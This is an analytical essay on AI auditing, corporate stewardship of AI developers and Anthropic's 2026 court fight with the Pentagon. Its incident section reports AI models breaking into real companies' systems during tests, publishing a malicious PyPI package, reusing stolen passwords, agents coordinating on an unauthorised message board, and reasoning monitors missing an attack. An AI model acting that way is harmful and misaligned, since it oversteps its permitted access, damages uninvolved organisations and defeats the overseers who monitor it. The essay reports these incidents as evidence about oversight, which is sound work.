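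METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. It also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately called a factor above 2 "plausible", although it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

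The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one. An outsider who had read only the public version could not have known that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, and adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

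### Who decides what the public reads

For the reviews in the first half of 2026, Anthropic could redact METR's text or veto publication. In the reviews that appeared, the only change it obtained on grounds of secrecy was to reword one minor point about how it had trained Opus 4.6. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if one was never published. Even so, a reviewer who knows that the company can suppress the whole document has a reason to soften its criticism. METR wanted to replace the veto with a right to redact only sensitive information, but Anthropic still had a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues in October.

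The November study had better terms, but its result was more heavily redacted. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

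That concern is reasonable, because if Anthropic has found a faster way to improve its models, publishing the method would help its rivals do the same and would hardly make the public safer. But a company also has commercial reasons to keep such a secret, and outsiders can't tell whether safety or money decided a particular redaction. METR helped by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check METR's conclusion for themselves, so they have to rely on their trust in METR.

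The Digital Services Act has a better solution. It lets the company redact the public copy and send the full report to the regulator. A company's own stewards could also request an outside review. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the August risk report but had not. He thinks the trustees should do so next time.

### Who found the 2026 break-ins?

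In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems during tests. These incidents are a good case for judging whether auditing works, because they were serious, they left records, and for some time nobody understood what had happened.

OpenAI's engineers took until July to understand what they had seen in May. METR arrived after the company had gone public about the incident and spent six unpaid days on site. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and some 700 joined the attack. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. Auditors who rely on a developer's logs therefore have to consider that the logs may be false even if every employee is honest.

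Anthropic started looking for similar cases two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day of starting. In each, Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built an exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional target. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also traces the discovery to OpenAI's announcement.

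In the most elaborate case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers get their software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords stolen from that company to gain further access. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic, Irregular and the victims had all missed it for about three months.

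Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. SecurityWeek reports that the company found the overlooked transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. METR had not yet examined anything, but Anthropic looked at the records because it had to hand them over. Anthropic then searched about 481 million more transcripts and found nothing else as serious. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, separately reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests.

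A yearly audit that finished in December 2025 would have come before all of Anthropic's incidents, and the next would have come months after the company found them itself. Even with better timing, a level 1 auditor who could only query the models could not have seen the incidents.

An auditor with the transcripts would have needed luck or a good question to find the first three incidents, which accounted for only six of the 141,006 runs. Reading 1,000 runs at random would have given about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and an even chance would have required reading about 15,400. AI agents can now do that much reading quickly, and Anthropic used them to search the transcripts in a day. The hard part was thinking to ask whether any of the supposedly sealed test environments had an open connection to the internet. An experienced security auditor might well have asked, and could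 have checked by trying to connect.

A fixed yearly checklist would probably not have included it. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour this bad, and the company had never run a test quite like the situation its models ended up in. Brundage and colleagues recommend extra reviews after serious incidents, which would have suited this case better. If OpenAI's disclosure had automatically triggered an outside review at every other developer, auditors would have started at about the same time as Anthropic did, and they would also have examined companies that were less eager to search.

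Outsiders could also have challenged Anthropic's first explanation. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since the models had "arguably reasonably" believed they were in a simulation. By September Anthropic instead said the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the internet was real. It also said it should not have based such strong claims on what Claude said it believed. When the researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

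Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this correction and for agreeing to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks with access to staff and transcripts. But for about six weeks the public had only the milder account, written by the company that had trained the models. The episode also shows a risk for auditors who plan to use AI to read transcripts. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the attack as a simulation.

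### People, secrets and money

Audits need fewer people than one might expect. METR's study of research speed took about 27 person-weeks. If five developers each needed that much work on each of the four kinds of risk in *Frontier AI Auditing* (deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence), a dozen full-time people could do it in a year. This is surely an underestimate, because METR asked one fairly narrow question and the company cooperated. A level 3 audit would need many more people, and some would have to know about biological weapons or chip security.

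But auditors would also have to be people whom the developers have not hired and are not about to hire. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Such rules protect independence but shrink the supply of auditors further, at least at first. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists from other organisations, so that no single firm has to have all the expertise.

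Letting auditors in also creates risks. An auditor who can copy model weights could lose them to a spy, and one who works for several developers could carry secrets from one to another. Companies preparing for a merger already deal with this by showing sensitive documents to a separate team that takes no part in business decisions. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises or on computers the developer monitors, provided that it cannot see which tests they run and prepare for them next time. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Software can also let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far Anthropic and the UK institute have tried it only on small systems outside normal use.

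A less familiar danger of outside testing is that it creates more places where a dangerous model runs without its usual safeguards. In the incidents at Anthropic, an outside firm built the test environments, and the models ran in them without those safeguards because Anthropic wanted to know what they could do. Anthropic has since set security requirements for such partners, and a law that compels audits should probably set some too.

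Cost is the weakest objection to audits. Even a developer just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold would spend only about 0.2% of its yearly revenue on a $1 million level 2 audit. Senior staff time and release delays could easily cost more than the auditor's fee. But the fee is small enough that a state could collect it from developers as a levy, as New York does to fund its AI office, and then choose and pay the auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

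## Do company safeguards hold when money is at stake?

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but someone inside the company still has to decide to give up the sales. Companies set up stewardship structures largely for that decision, which they have seldom faced. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come if serving the public becomes costly. The few publicly traded public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller than the AI developers and offer little guidance. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose board tried to remove its chief executive in November 2023 and failed.

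### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI's commercial business. The non-profit's directors had no duty to increase profits, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no vote in choosing them. The board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four members could dismiss Altman, and formally nobody could overrule them.

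On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that day. The board said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft heard about the decision only shortly before the public did.

Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and the colleagues who wanted to follow them. By Monday evening, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed it too. Many of the staff had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Many were probably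 also loyal to Altman, or angry that the board had explained so little.

Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive five days after the board dismissed him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff.

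The board kept its legal powers, and no court overruled it. But if the directors had held out, most of the employees would have left to build much the same models at Microsoft, where the board had no authority. The power to dismiss a chief executive has little effect if the staff and the main supplier of money and computers would rather follow the chief executive.

The case is an imperfect test of whether safeguards hold against profit. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had the authority to remove Altman but that his conduct did not require them to. The board might have won if it had been able to point to a particular dangerous model, had shown the staff its evidence and had a respected successor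 ready. Toner and McCauley were more pessimistic, writing in The Economist in 2024 that without outside oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives".

During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not. According to TIME, one of his reasons was that even directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust have duties to Anthropic's stockholders, so they could probably not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's directors had done. Those duties protect investors, but they may also make directors less willing to stop a dangerous model when doing so would be very expensive. Anthropic would also face the same kind of pressure as OpenAI, since its employees own shares and it buys computing power from two of its largest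 investors.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust has done

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it promised that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years. TIME, which saw the company's incorporation documents, reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had already passed the relevant fundraising milestones, so the trust would be entitled to fill two of five seats that July and three of five in November. The trustees took much longer to fill those seats.

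| Date of change | Directors chosen by the trust | Directors in total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (Jay Kreps joins) | 1 | 4 |
| May 2025 (Reed Hastings joins) | 2 | 5 |
| February 2026 (Chris Liddell joins) | 3 | 6 |
| April 2026 (Vas Narasimhan joins) | 4 | 7 |
| May 2026 (Kreps resigns) | 3 | 6 |

Anthropic announced the trustees' majority on 14 April 2026, more than a year before the public deadline but about seventeen months after the trustees could have had it. The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned and left his seat vacant.

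Some outsiders doubted that trust-appointed directors had made up a majority of the board, because Anthropic had not said who appointed Liddell. Commenters on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* guessed that the company was counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as a trust director. One recalled that her seat had passed to the trust in November 2024 and that the trustees had never replaced her. The charter that loops examined in October 2026 puts her in a seat elected by ordinary stockholders, which leaves Liddell as the trust's choice, so Anthropic's count was probably right. But if the commenter was right about 2024, the trustees could have replaced a company executive with an independent director and didn't.

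Nobody seems to have stopped the trustees from filling these seats. Suitable directors may be hard to find, since they need time, knowledge and no conflicts of interest. Anthropic also planned for the trust's role to grow gradually. Still, it is hard to be confident that trustees who are slow to use an undisputed power would use it in a fight with the chief executive.

The trustees and their expertise have also changed. Two of the original five, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, had worked closely on the dangers of advanced AI. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Two more founding trustees left in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice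 of California's Supreme Court. Cuéllar had co-led the California working group that recommended third-party audits, but he was no longer a trustee when the company listed its shares. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained from the original group.

The newer trustees bring other kinds of expertise. When Anthropic (2026) announced Ben Bernanke's appointment in July, it focused on the important subject of what AI might do to workers and economies. In 2023, however, the company said the trust could, for example, make sure that its leaders checked future models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else. The departures suggest that trustees qualified to judge those checks are scarce because the people who know most about AI risk tend to have, or soon get, jobs that conflict with the role.

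Not knowing the company's plans should be less of a problem for the trustees. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets them request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' secrets or avoiding effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

The trustees are said to have urged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. Dario Amodei confirmed the delay on X in October 2026, writing that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, Anthropic gave access only to a few partners that do defensive security work. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed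 a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, although the estimate of the cost is Amodei's own. He listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, in reply to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The delay is much weaker evidence about the trust, because the trustees' advice is private and outsiders cannot tell how far it changed the decision. If management already wanted to wait, the episode shows that the trustees can be sensible advisers. It doesn't show what would have happened if Amodei had wanted to release the model in February and the trustees had wanted him to stop.

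In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". Amodei now recommends it to other companies, but the trustees' appointments since then are weak evidence for changing that position.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic also made a written promise to restrain itself, in a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. From September 2023, the policy consisted largely of if-then rules. For instance, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it with stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version said the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

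The promise had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the hardest requirements are among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

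The difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it promises to do itself is clearest for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security projects, complete records of its critical development work, systematic tests of how its models behave, and regular risk reports, but it does not promise that these measures will make the system safe enough. It has agreed to follow the industry standards when it is confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

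Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is competition. It argues that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. One executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

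Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but ambiguous results were not persuasive, and US policymakers had shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth. Some of the future safeguards might also be impossible for any single company to achieve. RAND has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

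These are serious arguments, and a lone pause might achieve little. But Anthropic itself decided whether its promise still made sense, and it stood to gain from dropping it. It also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before the promise had forced it to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regards this as giving up hard commitments in favour of arguments that seem reasonable to the company, though he prefers an open withdrawal to a silent breach later. I doubt many outsiders now plan around the company's remaining voluntary commitments.

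Anthropic already had its first Mythos-class models in the month it dropped the promise, and it still held them back for four months. Defenders of the new policy can fairly say that the company stayed cautious without a rule, but with a rule, outsiders would have known in advance what to expect. Anthropic published three more versions of the policy by 26 May, making four in about thirteen weeks.

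The trust could advise on the February policy change but not veto it, because under the previous version the board approved changes after consulting the trustees. On 24 February, the trust's directors held three of the six board seats, counting Liddell, who had joined eleven days earlier, so they could not have outvoted the other three directors. They would have had a majority seven weeks later. Anthropic explained its reasons at length when it announced the new policy, but did not mention what the trustees thought of it.

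State law did not prevent this either. Anthropic meets its legal duties through documents separate from its better-known policy, including the Frontier Compliance Framework. An Illinois auditor may therefore check the company against that framework, while Anthropic remains free to rewrite the better-known policy.

### Critics and worried employees

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures. They complained that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and cited the company's abandoned promise to pause.

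Anthropic's filing lends the first complaint some support. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI speed up AI development, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. It will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. But the signatories disagree on a remedy because they include both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. Their number shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it is not evidence that the company is less safe than its competitors.

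Six days later Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

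Axios relied on unnamed insiders, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or several hundred. But these employees have seen models that outsiders have not, and their opinion also affects what a board can do. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 because the staff sided with the chief executive. If much of the staff came to fear the next model, directors who wanted to stop it would have the support that OpenAI's board lacked, although employees' shares would still lose value in a pause.

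Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. The company could easily afford a delay like the one for Mythos. It would lose far more from a pause of a year or two, because it would still have to pay for computing while rivals took the customers whose revenue was supposed to cover it.

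### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no comparable stewards. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are ordinary corporations whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half of the votes at Alphabet. These founders could put safety ahead of profit, since outside investors could hardly vote them out, but nobody can make them do it.

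Google has considered stronger arrangements and dropped them. In 2019 it dissolved an outside advisory council on AI about a week after announcing it. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give it more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. DeepMind has internal councils that review safety, but their members work for the company. Meta's Oversight Board is more independent and can overrule the company on individual posts on its social networks, but it has no authority over whether Meta releases an AI model.

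Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. The change attracted almost no attention for more than a year, which suggests that the status gives little protection when the controlling owner loses interest in it. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026.

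At these three companies, outsiders have to rely on the law, the founders' consciences and the published safety frameworks. A rule that applied only to companies with trusts or foundations would not cover any of them. Competition from them also weakens stewards at other companies, because a trustee who asks for a delay at Anthropic has to explain why the delay is worth letting Google or xAI go first.

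### Companies owned by foundations

Stewardship of this kind is new in AI but has a long history in northern Europe. Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less than others, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had earlier found that foundation-owned companies listed on the stock market performed at least as well as their peers.

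So a company can do well for decades under owners who are not trying to get rich, contrary to what some investors assume. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen also found, in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), that companies tended to perform better when the foundation kept some distance from them, for example by having different people on the two boards. Anthropic's trust keeps more distance from the company than OpenAI's foundation does, since many of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's company board.

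These studies measure profits, debt and survival, but provide little evidence about harm to outsiders. Foundation ownership may not cause the good results, because founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation when it is already sound. It is also easier for a brewer to be patient than for an AI developer whose lead over its rivals lasts a few months. Foundations may also be stable owners but not strict ones if they seldom replace managers.

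When a foundation steps in, it may do so for profit. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk pushed for faster change, and the chair and six other directors left the board after failing to agree with it. The foundation's own chair replaced the company's chair. Unlike OpenAI's staff, Novo Nordisk's managers could not ignore their steward, but the dispute was about how to run the business better.

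The German engineering company Bosch resembles Anthropic more closely because it separates voting rights from profits. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch but has no votes, while a trust has about 93% of the votes and almost no right to the profits. In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise employees who had supplied carmakers with engine software used to cheat on emissions tests. The trust's members had little to gain from those sales, but they evidently did not prevent them. Stewards without a financial motive can still fail to notice what the company is doing, or leave decisions to managers who are judged on sales.

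A government agency, the Danish Business Authority, also supervises Danish foundations and can remove board members who neglect their duties. In the United States, the attorneys general of California and Delaware have some authority over OpenAI's foundation because it is a charity. Anthropic's trust has no similar public supervisor, so no official could step in if its trustees left board seats empty for another year.

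## Can a company refuse a government? The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company takes a bigger risk when it refuses a government than when it delays a release. Anthropic lost sales when it held back Mythos, but nobody punished it for the delay. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly declined to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the next day President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued in two courts, won most of one case and lost the other.

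### The contract and the two refusals

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. National security users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than other customers had, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

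However, the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either rule. Once Claude was running on military systems, the company could not see what anyone asked it to do. If an officer had broken the rules, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

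In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new military platform for Claude, and the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Amodei defended the restrictions on different grounds. He said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. This is a manufacturer's warning about its own product, and an army would be unwise to ignore it. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. The point about existing law concerns what the law should forbid, so it is much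 more open to the objection that elected officials should decide.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later described another source of friction. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered to allow exceptions to their two rules if the Pentagon called the company for permission when the need arose. If he reported the offer accurately, it was a bad one, because commanders would not want to call a supplier for permission during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in military decisions.

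### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without its restrictions. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential, even though the first treated it as a danger to national security.

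On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Trump replied on social media the following afternoon. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his post would have stopped an airline that carries soldiers from using Claude to answer customers' questions.

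Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memo that Michael had dated 2 March, the first working day after the posts. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws against sabotage

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of the military code, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The statute lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

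The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. In an urgent case, an agency can act first and hear from the supplier afterwards. Both laws require the official to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Challenges under the 2018 law must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so on 9 March Anthropic sued there as well as in California. The two courts disagreed on almost every question they both considered.

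| Question | Lin, in California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the Pentagon use? | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Did Anthropic's conduct fit the statute? | No | Yes |
| Does the designation stand? | No | Yes |

### Lin rules for Anthropic

On 26 March, 27 days after the posts, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applied while the case continued. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation. She made the suspension permanent on 27 August.

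Anthropic's main claim was that officials had retaliated against it for speech protected by the First Amendment. It had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same had Anthropic not spoken.

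Much of the evidence came from officials themselves. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two restrictions had been in force for about two years, but Lin found no record that anyone at the Pentagon had treated them as a security risk before the dispute became public.

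The second claim was that the government had denied Anthropic due process, meaning notice of the accusation and a chance to answer it. Lin thought a hearing could have changed the outcome because the memo contained a basic mistake. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, but Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers later dropped this argument and said the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had secretly sabotaged.

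Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had gone beyond what the statute allowed. Lin agreed, because section 3252 is about covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped steps the law requires. He never explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, Anthropic's opponent in the negotiations, although the Pentagon's rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. The boycott had an even weaker legal basis, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it.

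Lin ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, a claim she thought the company had barely argued. She also ruled against it on one claim involving NASA and four other agencies that had taken only interim steps. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude at any time, provided it did so lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon

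The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war.

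By the hearing in May, the panel had split. Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. The Pentagon reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June. On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Henderson dissented.

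Katsas's opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) focuses on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Katsas also pointed to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in an overseas military operation. He said this dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. On free speech, he found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

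Lin's account of such incidents is much milder. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, because it was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use in the military operation when talking to a software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

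Katsas pointed out that a refusal trained into a model before delivery can disrupt an operation even if the company has no access to the model afterwards, and Lin's findings do not remove this problem. Testing will catch some of these refusals, but nobody can test every order a soldier might give.

It is harder to see why an openly declared restriction counts as manipulating a product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind. Under the majority's interpretation, the same law could cover a supplier that tells the army what its product will not do and a supplier that hides a fault in it. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)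 that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

The two courts also treated the right to a hearing differently. Lin relied partly on an 18 August D.C. Circuit ruling on Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. As she read it, the government must hear a company before applying such a label unless it can show a specific need for haste. Five weeks later the D.C. Circuit panel accepted that Anthropic had received prompt notice of its exclusion and a fair chance to contest it afterwards.

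### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split on the panel and the conflict with Lin's reasoning make a rehearing more likely.

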